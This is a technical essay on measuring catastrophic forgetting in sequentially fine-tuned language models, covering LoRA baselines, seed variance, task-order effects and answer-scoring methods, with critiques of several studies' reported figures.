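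A second comparison contains a far more extreme case. Lu tried each baseline at three ranks and kept the rank with the highest final average. (The rank is the inner dimension of LoRA's two thin matrices and limits how complex a change they can make.) On Mistral-7B, PiSSA forgot only 2.3 points, compared with 10.5 for LoRA, but its final average was 52%, compared with LoRA's 80%. The average best scores were 55% for PiSSA and 90% for LoRA.

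On Mistral, as on InternLM, PiSSA's best scores were barely above the 53% a model would get by always giving the most common label, and it then lost roughly that small margin. The training probably failed, since PiSSA reached 84% on Qwen3-8B in the same comparison. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put PiSSA second on Mistral.

After further runs, ReCoLoRA's average forgetting on Mistral was 5.9 points, against 10.1 to 11.1 for the baselines. Lu calls this the lowest in the table, but PiSSA's 2.3 is lower. Lu seems to have excluded PiSSA's result without saying so. Excluding a model that barely learned is sensible, but the forgetting score doesn't show how much a model learned.

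Protecting old skills can have a similar effect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lu tried a version of static ReCoLoRA that freezes the parts of the adapter used by earlier tasks. Forgetting fell from 7.2 to 3.8 points, but the average best score fell from 90.3 to 85.9, so the final average was a point lower than without freezing.

The opposite happened when Lu removed the two-step schedule from static ReCoLoRA on Qwen3-8B. The model still learned the tasks well, with an average best score of 89%, but then lost 23 points to forgetting. Its final average of 65% was still 13 points higher than that of PiSSA on Mistral, whose forgetting score was ten times better. The standard deviation over seeds was 24 points, so some runs must have scored much lower than others.

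There is a mathematical reason to expect weak training to look good on this measure. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, approximate the increase in the old tasks' loss after a small change Δ in the weights as

½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here H describes how sharply the old loss curves around the current weights. The formula assumes the model is already near a minimum of that loss. Because Δ appears twice, halving the weight change cuts the increase in the old loss to a quarter, but for small steps it cuts the benefit to the new task only by about half. A method can therefore reduce forgetting just by moving the weights less. To rule this out, they compare methods whose weight changes have the same expected squared size.

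Smaller changes may still be the right choice, as they were when Joshi and colleagues trained a model to use tools. But it is a mistake to credit a method with protecting old skills when it has only learned new ones less well. For a sequence of 100 tasks, *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) reports the average accuracy just after training on each task, along with the final average and the forgetting score, which would expose this mistake. With the first figure, a reader could quickly spot PiSSA's failure on Mistral.

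### How far a single run can mislead

The second comparison also tests the full version of ReCoLoRA, which merges what the model has just learned into the weights and recomputes their main components before each new task. Lu first ran every method with one seed. The best baseline in all four cases was LoRA at rank 64, and ReCoLoRA beat it by 6.5 points on Mistral, the largest gain in the table. Lu then repeated only ReCoLoRA with two more seeds.

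| Model | LoRA, one seed | ReCoLoRA, one seed | ReCoLoRA, three seeds | Lead, one seed | Lead, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.04 | 88.66 | 88.63 | +0.62 | +0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.79 | 86.34 | 83.24 | +6.55 | +3.45 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 87.47 | 88.02 | 87.46 | +0.55 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.22 | 83.20 | 84.65 | −2.02 | −0.57 |

On Mistral, ReCoLoRA's lead shrank by almost half. The first run was the best of the three, and one of the new runs scored 79.1%, below the LoRA baseline. Forgetting changed even more, from 1.6 points in the first run to an average of 5.9. But on Llama, the first run was ReCoLoRA's worst and made a near tie look like a clear defeat.

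The limited number of test examples can't explain this spread. If Lu tested on all the SST-2, MRPC and RTE validation examples and 1,000 from each of the other tasks, chance would typically shift the six-task average by only about 0.6 of a point. The three Mistral runs span seven points, so the training must have turned out differently from run to run. A more reliable estimate would have required more training runs rather than more test examples.

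Even the 3.45-point lead is uncertain, because an average of three runs that vary this much has a typical error of about two points, and the LoRA figure comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, Lu also ran O-LoRA on Mistral with three seeds, and it averaged 82.6%, 0.7 points below ReCoLoRA.

Lu reports the reruns openly and calls the Mistral result favorable but sensitive to the seed, but describes the advantage as robust on Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-7B. Only the Qwen result supports that description, with a lead of about half a point, because the three-seed average on InternLM is level with LoRA's. The abstract claims the best final average on three of four models, which is true only for the first seed.

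### Other studies with sentiment and paraphrase tasks

Other recent studies also find, as Haque and Lu did, that sequential training usually lowers a model's accuracy on earlier tasks. The size of the drop varies widely between studies, and differences in learning account for a good part of that variation.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, also trains on SST-2 and then MRPC, followed by RTE, QNLI and QQP. Steele fine-tunes RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using LoRA adapters of three ranks, with three seeds for each rank.

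| Adapter | Forgetting (points) | Final average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 8.8 | 63.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 11.1 | 66.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 10.8 | 70.2 |
| Separate adapter per task, rank 8 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Steele emphasizes that forgetting varies little with rank. But the rank-4 adapter, which forgets the least among the shared adapters, also has the lowest final average, six points below that of the rank-16 adapter. If forgetting is an average over the four earlier tasks, the average score just after training was about 71% at rank 4 and 79% at rank 16, so the larger adapter learned more and forgot only slightly more.

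The separate adapters forgot nothing but ended level with the shared rank-16 adapter, which had lost almost 11 points, so they must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. The pattern is the same as in TaskBank, but stronger. It again suggests that earlier tasks helped with later ones, although the separate and shared adapters also differ in rank.

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Ashish Pandey trained BERT on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2 in that order, which puts paraphrase before sentiment. Over five seeds, training all the weights led to 19.9 points of forgetting and LoRA led to 0.6, which the paper presents as a 97% reduction. But LoRA's final average was 59.5%, five points lower than when all the weights were trained.

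The average score just after training explains why. It works out to about 79% when all the weights were trained and 60% with LoRA. Always giving the most common label would also score about 60% on these four tasks, if CoLA's most common label covers about 70% of its sentences. So the LoRA model may have learned very little, much like PiSSA on Mistral. A secondary experiment with RoBERTa gave nearly the same result, with 1.7 points of forgetting and a final average of 59.3%.

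The learning rate is a likely cause. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, which is a common choice for training all the weights but low for LoRA. In *ChainLoRA*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train LoRA adapters at ten times that rate, though on larger models. Pandey acknowledges that LoRA's lower forgetting came with lower final accuracy, and recommends reporting the two together with results for each task.

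Pandey also extended the LoRA run to six tasks by adding QNLI and WNLI, a small pronoun-resolution task. Average forgetting was 5.6 points, but MRPC alone lost between 35.8 and 37.5 points, and forgetting rose sharply once QNLI training began. As in the earlier label-switching example, a model that went from labeling every pair "equivalent" to labeling none that way would lose about 36 points. The observed loss is so close to this that the model may never have learned to compare the sentences and may only have changed the label it predicted by default.

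Yin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on the 15-task benchmark. Ordinary LoRA, trained on one task after another, finished with an average score of 68.7% over three task orders, compared with 73.5% for O-LoRA. Lu also found O-LoRA ahead, by about one point on Qwen3-8B and about two on Mistral.

They also report that, in a separate sequence of written-instruction tasks, a model trained with their own method learned the sentiment task SST-2 second and scored zero on it by the sixth task. Always answering "positive" would get about half the sentences right, so the model had probably stopped giving either label. The other tasks cover dialogue, summarization, question answering and information extraction. None involves paraphrase, so a drop to zero on SST-2 after a paraphrase stage would not by itself show that learning about paraphrase was the cause.

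## Does the order of the tasks change the result?

Haque and Lu each used a single order, so their results can't show how much the order mattered. Other experiments suggest it matters a lot when the training method does nothing to prevent forgetting. In one widely used benchmark, plain fine-tuning on the same five datasets ended with an average accuracy of about 4% in one order and more than 20% in two others. With methods that prevent forgetting well, the difference between orders is often less than one percentage point.

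### Three effects of order

A task trained early has more later stages during which it can lose accuracy. The loss also depends on the later tasks, because training on a similar task may preserve or even restore an old skill. The last task always scores zero forgetting, so changing the order can change which tasks the forgetting score covers.

In this invented example, a model trains on the same three tasks in two orders, with MRPC first in both.

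| Order | MRPC after stage 1 | MRPC after stage 2 | MRPC after stage 3 | Loss on the middle task | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, SST-2, QQP | 88 | 76 | 84 | 4 (SST-2) | 4.0 |
| MRPC, QQP, SST-2 | 88 | 87 | 76 | 9 (QQP) | 10.5 |

Two stages follow MRPC in both orders. In the first order, the MRPC score drops 12 points during the SST-2 stage, then regains eight during the stage for QQP, the other paraphrase task. The second order ends with the sentiment stage, so no later stage can restore the MRPC score. The two overall scores also cover different tasks, because the first leaves out QQP and the second leaves out SST-2. The overall scores alone, 4.0 and 10.5, don't show how much of the gap comes from the lack of recovery and how much from the difference in tasks.

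A late QQP stage may not restore performance on MRPC. The two tasks have opposite majority labels, so training on QQP could just as well push the model toward wrong answers on MRPC. Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested whether learning one task helps T5 with a related one. Training on QQP first raised the MRPC score from 84.6 to 85.0 with the full data, but lowered it from 86.9 to 84.3 with five examples per class. Training on IMDB first raised the SST-2 score from 58.2 to 84.4 with five examples per class. MRPC had less room to improve, and these tests measured help with a new task rather than recovery of an old one. Still, the results give little reason to expect QQP to restore MRPC performance.

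### Four orders of the five-dataset benchmark

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues published BERT's final accuracy on each dataset for all four of their training orders. The results for plain fine-tuning are below, in percent, with the datasets listed in the order BERT was trained on them.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | Yelp 1.1 | AG News 0.0 | DBpedia 0.0 | Amazon 4.3 | Yahoo 68.7 | 14.8 |
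| ii | DBpedia 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | AG News 3.1 | Amazon 57.9 | Yelp 48.9 | 22.0 |
| iii | Yelp 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | Amazon 1.3 | DBpedia 11.4 | AG News 93.9 | 21.3 |
| iv | AG News 0.0 | Yelp 0.0 | Amazon 0.0 | Yahoo 14.1 | DBpedia 8.1 | 4.4 |

Amazon comes fourth in both order i and order ii, so only one stage follows it. The model's final score on Amazon was 57.9% when that stage was Yelp and 4.3% when it was Yahoo. A model trained on Amazon alone scored 60.1%, so training on Yelp, which uses the same labels as Amazon, caused almost no forgetting. After training on Yahoo, the model was presumably assigning product reviews to Yahoo's question categories.

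The number of later stages made little difference here because one unrelated stage wiped out nearly everything. Losses build up more gradually when a method protects earlier tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues' method, IDBR, does this by replaying a few old examples and limiting changes to the model's internal representations. Their paper, *Continual Learning for Text Classification with Information Disentanglement Based Regularization* (2021), reports average forgetting of 0.8 points after two tasks, 2.4 after three and 2.9 after five.

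In orders i and iii, most of the final average comes from the last dataset. In order i, Yahoo contributes 13.7 of the 14.8 points. Order iv has the lowest average partly because DBpedia came last and the model scored only 8.1% on it just after training, which means the model failed to learn it rather than forgot it. A model trained on all five datasets together scored 95.9% on DBpedia, so the dataset isn't hard.

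The averages in the table come from the scores for each dataset. The summary in the same paper gives 27.8 for order ii and 26.7 for order iii, which don't match those scores.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues used their own numbering of the task orders when they reprinted the summary figures, and they matched the figures to the orders in reverse. As a result, the summary figure for order iv, 4.5, appears beside the order that ends with Yahoo. The mistake doesn't affect the mean over the four orders, but it would mislead anyone looking for the hardest order.

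Which order is hardest may depend on the set-up. When Huang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning on three of the same orders with smaller training sets, the ranking was reversed. Order iv scored 32.4%, order iii 32.2% and order ii 26.4%. This is probably because their model learned DBpedia properly, so training on it last raised the average.

### Comparing methods on a single order

Razdaibiedina and colleagues also collected results for T5 on three orders of four datasets, with 16 training examples per task. The table shows final average accuracy in percent. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. LFPT5 trains one shared prompt (a series of learned vectors placed before the input) and rehearses old tasks using examples it generates itself.

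| Order | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | LFPT5 | Progressive Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo, AG News | 18.9 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 75.2 |
| DBpedia, Amazon, AG News, Yahoo | 24.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 75.0 |
| Yahoo, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia | 41.7 | 44.8 | 57.9 | 75.1 |

EWC beats plain fine-tuning by 20 points on the first order and by 3 on the last. Testing only one of these orders could have made EWC look like a large improvement or hardly worth using.

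Progressive Prompts varies by only 0.2 points across task orders. It trains a separate prompt for each task, then freezes it, and never changes the model. Later training therefore can't reduce performance on an earlier task, and order can only affect how much the earlier prompts help with later tasks. Some methods that change shared weights are nearly as stable. On the four BERT orders, IDBR ranged from 75.9% to 76.7%. MBPA++, which stores old examples and briefly retrains on similar ones before each answer, ranged from 70.2% to 70.9%.

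In newer models too, the order of the tasks can change which method scores best. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on four datasets, including SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. With SQuAD last, average task scores were 45.9 for training on randomly selected examples, 47.3 for EWC and 48.4 for O-LoRA. With SQuAD second, they were 51.6, 50.7 and 49.2, which reverses the ranking. The gaps are small enough that chance may have played a part.

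*Bisecle* (2025) shows a larger change, in a model that answers questions about videos. The baseline forgot between 5.6 and 12.9 points across four task orders. The new method nearly halved forgetting on one order, from 5.6 to 2.9 points, but raised it on another, from 5.9 to 7.2. It forgot less than the baseline on two orders and more on the other two, and its mean forgetting was 6.2 points, against 7.9 for the baseline. The new method was still better overall because its accuracy was higher on every order, but the near-halving was partly due to a lucky choice of order.

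### Studies that found large effects

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, trained small networks to classify striped patterns. They used 21 sets of three tasks and swapped only the last two in each. The swap changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by six. Part of the change in forgetting may arise because the measure leaves out the last task, which differs between the two orders, but that can't explain the change in accuracy.

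For each of 14 sets of six tasks, they then trained a baseline network, a second network with the same task order but a new seed, and a third with a new order. Changing the order shifted accuracy and forgetting significantly more than changing the seed. The comparison with a new seed makes the result convincing for networks like these, which start from random weights and use one output layer for every task. They also found that order had a smaller effect in sequences of ten image tasks than in sequences of five, although the longer and shorter sequences came from different datasets.

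Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, tested all 120 orders of five text tasks made from newsgroup posts. For seven existing methods, the standard deviation of final accuracy across the orders ranged from 7.5 to 11.1 points. However, the inputs were weighted word counts rather than text for a pretrained language model. The same four outputs also stood for different newsgroups in each task, and at test time the model had no information about which task each example came from, so the tasks were especially likely to conflict.

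The paper's experiments used one fixed random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between reruns of the same order. Some of the paper's other figures are also doubtful. On five digit-recognition tasks, one method has a final average of 88.5% and a forgetting score of 32.0. The five final scores fall short of 100% by a total of 57.5 points, so the forgetting score, which the paper defines as the average loss over the four earlier tasks, can't exceed 14.4.

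### Studies that found small effects

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, by contrast, judged the overall effect of task order insignificant in *A continual learning survey* (2019). They tested three orders of ten tasks on each of two image datasets. On one dataset, they expected an easy-to-hard order to help. Two methods did gain slightly from it, but two others did better in the reverse order.

Each task in these experiments had its own output layer, and the model was told which task each input came from, so it couldn't label a bird as a fungus. This removes one of the main causes of loss on the five-dataset benchmark. Three orders are also a small sample of the more than three million possible. In one exception, on the second dataset, a method called EBLL beat its predecessor by 7.9 points in one order, by 1.1 in another and hardly at all in the third.

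Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Predicting Task Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Frankle and colleagues (2023) found that a linear function predicts perplexity on the validation data regardless of the task, the model architecture or the order of the tasks. This is evidence for a common pattern of decline, but it doesn't directly measure how accuracy differs between orders. A small change in the probabilities could move many answers from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", or none.

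In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT and similar models on Yahoo, Yelp, MNLI and CoLA, then repeated the experiment in reverse order. Order affected how well the models learned the later tasks. When CoLA came last, ALBERT's accuracy on it was 6.5 points lower than when it trained on CoLA alone, but for BERT the difference was only 0.6 points. These orders may show an unusually large effect, since the researchers chose them after preliminary runs to best illustrate the influence of order.

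The two sets of results are compatible if order matters mainly when tasks compete for the same outputs. Pretraining may reduce the effect of order, but it doesn't remove it. BERT and T5 were already pretrained and still showed the large differences above.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, suggests that the learning-rate schedule explains the disagreement. Chen trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with answers in two conflicting formats and varied only how the examples were arranged. Across eight arrangements that alternated or mixed the formats, the share of answers in one format varied by 22 percentage points with a constant learning rate, but by only four when the rate decayed toward zero.

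But the learning rate schedule made little difference when the model trained on all of one format and then all of the other. Even when the learning rate decayed, the results for this order were very different from those for the mixed orders. This order is also the closest to a sequence of separate tasks, so the schedule alone probably can't explain the disagreement about task order.

### A theoretical case for alternating dissimilar tasks

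Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derive the effect of order exactly for linear models. Each task has an ideal set of weights, and a model's error on the task is the squared distance between its weights and the ideal ones. The main assumptions are:

- The model has more weights (p) than each task has training examples (n).
- Input features are independent and follow a normal distribution.
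- Every task has the same number of examples and the same amount of noise.
- Each stage fits its own training data perfectly while changing the weights as little as possible.
- For the results on order, every task's ideal weights have the same overall size.

Let r = 1 − n/p, and let d(i,j) be the squared distance between the ideal weights of the tasks in positions i and j. The part of forgetting that depends on order is then

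sum of c(i,j) × d(i,j) over all pairs with i < j, divided by T−1

c(i,j) = (1 − r) × (r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j))

The coefficient c is smallest for neighboring tasks near the start of the sequence and can be negative there, so forgetting is lower when very different tasks are adjacent early on. For four or six tasks split into two equal groups, with identical ideal weights within each group, strict alternation between the groups provably gives the least forgetting.

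However, their formulas also imply that alternation does not improve the finished model in this case. The table gives the errors for four tasks in two unrelated groups, A and B, calculated for r = 1/2, no noise and ideal weights of length one. Lower is better in every column, and forgetting is the average rise in error on the first three tasks.

| Order | Average error just after training | Average final error | Forgetting |
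|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The final error is the same for every order because the total distance from each task to the others is the same. The model forgets less in the alternating order only because it learns each task less well at that task's own stage. Choosing the order by forgetting score alone would therefore not reduce the final error.

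Order affects the final error when two tasks are similar and the third is different. Suppose MRPC and QQP had identical ideal weights and SST-2 had different ones. By the same formulas, training on SST-2 first gives the lowest final error. Forgetting is equally low whether SST-2 comes first or second, and training on it last gives the most forgetting and the highest final error. MRPC and QQP aren't identical, so this is a prediction to test rather than a recommendation.

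Experiments outside the linear model give mixed support. When Lin and colleagues trained a small network on digit tasks, one of the two alternating orders always had the least forgetting. Bell and Lawrence also found less forgetting when neighboring tasks differed more, but these orders did significantly better than a random order on only one of four benchmarks. In *CL²GEC* (2025), a study of Chinese grammar correction, placing similar subjects together often worsened backward transfer for a Qwen model but seemed to help a LLaMA model.

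### Choosing which orders to test

Four tasks have 24 possible orders, few enough to test them all with a small model or LoRA. Training each order separately takes 96 stages in total. Orders that begin with the same tasks can share those early stages, which reduces the total to 64, but they then also share any chance errors from those stages.

Testing only a few orders, chosen so that each task takes each position once, requires less compute. Huang and colleagues did this for three tasks by moving the first task to the end each time. Plain fine-tuning averaged 25.8% in the order AG News, Yelp, Yahoo; 36.6% in Yelp, Yahoo, AG News; and 41.0% in Yahoo, AG News, Yelp. These orders balance position but not the similarity between neighboring tasks, because Yelp never comes directly before AG News.

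With four tasks, four orders can balance both:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | QQP |
| 2 | MRPC | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI |
| 3 | QQP | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
| 4 | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC |

Across the four orders, each task takes each position once and comes directly before every other task once. QQP follows MRPC immediately in order 2 and after a gap in order 1, so the tester can also look for signs that training on QQP restores performance on MRPC. But four orders can't cover every combination of earlier tasks, so rare bad sequences may go unnoticed.

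Forgetting cannot be measured for the last task in an order because no training follows it. One solution is to end every order with the same extra stage, such as AG News, and leave that stage out of the score. All four tasks then have at least one later stage, so every forgetting score covers the same tasks.

A report should give the mean over orders, the standard deviation and the worst result, for both final average and forgetting. It should also state how many orders were tried, because the worst of 24 is usually worse than the worst of four. People whose tasks arrive unpredictably need to know the worst result, though anyone who can choose the order may care most about the best one.

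Seeds need their own column. If each order has several runs with different seeds, the tester can estimate how much of the variation comes from order:

variance due to order ≈ variance of the order averages − (variance between seeds / number of seeds)

Suppose the average scores for different task orders have a standard deviation of three points, and so do repeated runs of one order. With three seeds per order, the variance due to order is about 9 − 9/3 = 6, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With one seed per order, it is 9 − 9 = 0, so chance alone could explain the whole spread. An experiment with one seed per order can't separate the effect of order from chance, even if it covers every order.

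### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The studies that found large effects differ from those that found small ones in several ways at once, so a useful experiment would vary each factor separately. A researcher could train one small language model on SST-2, MRPC, QQP and MNLI in all 24 orders, with three seeds per order, equal training steps for each task and the extra final stage. A second set of runs would start from random weights. Repeating both sets with a constant and a decaying learning rate gives 288 sequences.

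The tester would score every finished model twice, once allowing only the labels of the task being tested and once allowing the labels of all four tasks. This needs no extra training. Recording perplexity on the same examples would show whether the regular pattern that Kleiman and colleagues describe can occur alongside large differences in accuracy.

If task order mattered more than the seed only when the model could choose from every task's labels, competition between outputs would explain why the image survey found so little effect of order. If order mattered only for models that started from random weights, we could infer little about language models from results on small networks. If order had a large effect on the pretrained model even when only the right task's labels were allowed, any comparison of methods on a single order would be unreliable.

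## Does the way earlier tasks are re-tested change the result?

The way earlier tasks are re-tested can greatly change the result. In one set of 15-task experiments, about half of the measured forgetting disappeared when the software restricted the model's output to the permitted labels. Experimenters also have to decide how much to tell the model about the task, when to test it, and how many examples and runs to use.

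### Reading the answer

In free generation, the model writes an answer and the tester compares it with the correct label. In label scoring, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each permitted label and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on SST-2 and then MRPC answers a sentiment question with "paraphrase". The table gives invented probabilities for two reviews.

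| Review | "positive" | "negative" | "paraphrase" | "not paraphrase" | Free generation | Label scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dull film that never ends" | 1% | 6% | 70% | 20% | wrong | right |
| "a warm and funny surprise" | 2% | 5% | 65% | 25% | wrong | wrong |

The model writes "paraphrase" for both reviews, so both answers are wrong under free generation. Label scoring compares only "positive" and "negative". The correct label still scores higher for the first review but not for the second, so only the first counts as correct.

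Which method is better depends on how people will use the model. If a shop's software restricts a classifier to two labels, label scoring measures the results the shop would get. Free generation is the better measure when users see whatever the model writes.

The two methods also have different floors. A model that answers "paraphrase" to every review scores zero under free generation, but under label scoring it would get about half of the SST-2 reviews right even if it had no sentiment skill left. Its measured loss could therefore be 94 points under free generation but 44 under label scoring.

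*GRID* (Tiwari, Pal and colleagues, 2025) reports backward transfer for models trained on the 15-task benchmark in three different orders, tested with and without a restriction on the output. The restriction limits the model to tokens (words or pieces of words) from the task's labels. This is close to label scoring, although the model still builds its answer one token at a time. The figures are in percentage points.

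| Model | Backward transfer, any text allowed | Backward transfer, only the task's labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | −68.6 | −34.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −79.6 | −43.9 |

The remaining loss is large, so the models' errors went beyond giving the wrong kind of answer. But the left column alone makes the forgetting look about twice as large.

Changing the answer format can also turn an apparent loss into a gain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they compared showed a commonsense deficit, which they put at 3.0 points. When they asked the same questions again in a constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The agreement among the 12 runs was weak evidence of a real loss because the same flaw in the test affected every run.

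The prompts ask for a final line in a fixed format, and the fine-tuned models often leave it out. The next table shows a Qwen model's scores in percent, first for all answers and then for only those that include the line.

| Test | Base model, all | Fine-tuned, all | Base model, with line | Fine-tuned, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
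| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

The math loss shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2, and the other two shrink by about 40%. These smaller losses may understate the forgetting, because the fine-tuned model left out the line on 18% of the math questions and 46% of the logic questions, and those may have been the harder ones. Asking every question again in a constrained format, as with the commonsense test, avoids this problem.

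*SEFE* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, calls answering in the wrong style "superficial forgetting" and giving wrong content in the right format "essential forgetting". Rewriting 10% of the training data in other answer styles greatly reduced superficial forgetting. So a tester who relies on free generation may credit a training method with preserving knowledge when it has mainly preserved the answer format.

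Free and constrained answers agree much more closely when a model hasn't been trained on a sequence of tasks. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compares the two in five models. On SST-5, a five-label version of the movie-review task, the constraint changed whether the answer was correct in fewer than 0.3% of cases for every model. If the two scores are equal at first but differ after the MRPC stage, the later training has probably changed how the model answers.

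But constraining the output can also lower accuracy. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, it turned 11.6% of answers on a 77-label banking task from right to wrong and corrected only 1.7%. When the model picks permitted tokens one at a time, an early choice can commit it to the wrong label. Scoring each complete label avoids this particular problem.

### Small rules that change the score

Scoring freely generated answers requires a rule for matching text to labels. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is "false" and the model writes "Fal". Exact matching marks this wrong, though the model apparently chose the right label.

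A looser scoring rule can be far worse. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) counts a response to a trivia question as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere. That is sensible for trivia, but it would fail with the labels in Haque's prompts. Because "not paraphrase" contains "paraphrase", a model that wrote "not paraphrase" for every MRPC pair would score 100%. The labels "incorrect" and "correct" overlap in the same way.

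Label scoring has a similar problem when labels differ in length. The loss on a label is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so longer labels tend to have higher losses. The sparse memory study therefore uses the mean loss per token for its multiple-choice test, although the mean can favor longer labels instead.

Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 60% and "not" 40%, and always follows "not" with "paraphrase". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

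| Label | Loss on each token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrase" | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| "not paraphrase" | 0.92, 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Summing the token log-probabilities selects "paraphrase", the more likely label under the model. Averaging them selects "not paraphrase", because its second token has a log-probability near zero, which shrinks the average to about half the size of the sum. The simplest solution is to choose labels with the same number of tokens, such as "yes" and "no", after checking how the model's tokenizer splits them.

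The wording of the question matters even under label scoring. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks and tested its general abilities with two forms of each question. One form is plain text to complete, such as "The capital city of Japan is". The other adds an instruction to choose from numbered options, so the right answer is "4" instead of "Tokyo". In both forms, the model's answer was the label with the highest probability.

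By the end of training, accuracy had fallen by 10.2 points on the instruction form and risen by 1.9 on the plain form. Changing the prompt between the first and last tests could therefore create or hide a loss of this size. The prompt has to stay the same throughout, and repeating the tests with a second fixed prompt would show how much the result depends on the wording.

### Telling the model which task it faces

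In task-incremental learning, the model is told at test time which task each example comes from. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from domain-incremental learning, in which the tasks share one format and the model isn't told the task. A tester can supply task identity in several ways, and each removes different errors. The table illustrates these with an SST-2 review.

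| What the tester supplies | Errors still possible after the MRPC stage |
|---|---|
| The review alone | a paraphrase label, or the wrong sentiment |
| The review with a written instruction | the same errors, though a paraphrase label is less likely |
| The two permitted labels | the wrong sentiment |
| A separate output layer for SST-2, above shared weights | the wrong sentiment, if the shared weights no longer suit that layer |
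| A separate adapter or prompt for SST-2, with everything else frozen | only the errors the model already made just after the SST-2 stage |

The last row describes Lu's TaskBank and Progressive Prompts, for which forgetting is zero by construction. This result shows that the software loaded the right files, but it doesn't measure whether a shared model can retain a skill.

Tiwari and colleagues tested Progressive Prompts without using task identity to select prompts. The model received all the learned prompts together and had to infer the task from the input. On T5-large, average backward transfer over six task orders was −66.8 points. The method wasn't designed for this condition, so the result doesn't refute its original claim. But the difference between 0 with task identity and −66.8 without it comes from the test conditions, since later training left the old prompts unchanged in both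 cases.

The accuracy figures beside those losses seem to come from a different test. Progressive Prompts is reported to average 76% accuracy. If its accuracy on the 14 earlier tasks fell by 66.8 points on average, its final average on them can't be above 33.2%. Even with a perfect score on the last task, its average across all 15 would be at most 38%. Unless the paper defines backward transfer in an unusual way, the 76% must come from tests that gave the model more help or from an earlier point in training.

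The main BERT comparison in Razdaibiedina and colleagues' paper also mixes test conditions. It compares Progressive Prompts, which is told which task each example belongs to and has a separate output layer for each task, with four rows of results copied from de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, whose models had to choose among all 33 classes. Symbols mark the source of each row and the methods that replay old data, but nothing marks which methods were told the task.

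| Method | Task identity at test time | Average accuracy over four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | no | 18.4 |
| Replay | no | 57.8 |
| A-GEM (uses stored examples to limit weight changes) | no | 66.9 |
| MBPA++ | no | 70.6 |
| Progressive Prompts | yes | 77.9 |

Task identity may account for little of the 7.3-point lead over MBPA++, though it's hard to say exactly how much. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues' model trained on all five datasets together reached 73.6% without task identity, close to the 73.9% that Razdaibiedina and colleagues report for separately fine-tuned models. A well-trained model can apparently distinguish a news story from a product review using the text alone.

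The figure for plain fine-tuning depends much more on how the model is tested. In two of the four orders, that model ended with 0.0% on AG News. Random guessing among the four news labels would give 25%, so the model must almost never have chosen a news label. Restricting its answers to those four labels would probably have raised the score a great deal, even if the model had lost all ability to sort news.

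The 15-task results in Razdaibiedina and colleagues' paper have a similar pattern. With 200 training examples per class, plain fine-tuning ended at 42.4% for BERT and 8.3% for T5. Random guessing among each task's own labels would average roughly 37%. T5 wrote its labels as words, and its score is so far below guessing that many of its answers were probably not valid labels for the task. BERT used a separate output layer for each task, which ruled out this kind of error, so it may have retained little more than T5 despite its higher score.

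### When to test

Most experimenters re-test earlier tasks only at the end of each stage, so they can miss a temporary collapse like the one Palit and colleagues found in small transformers.

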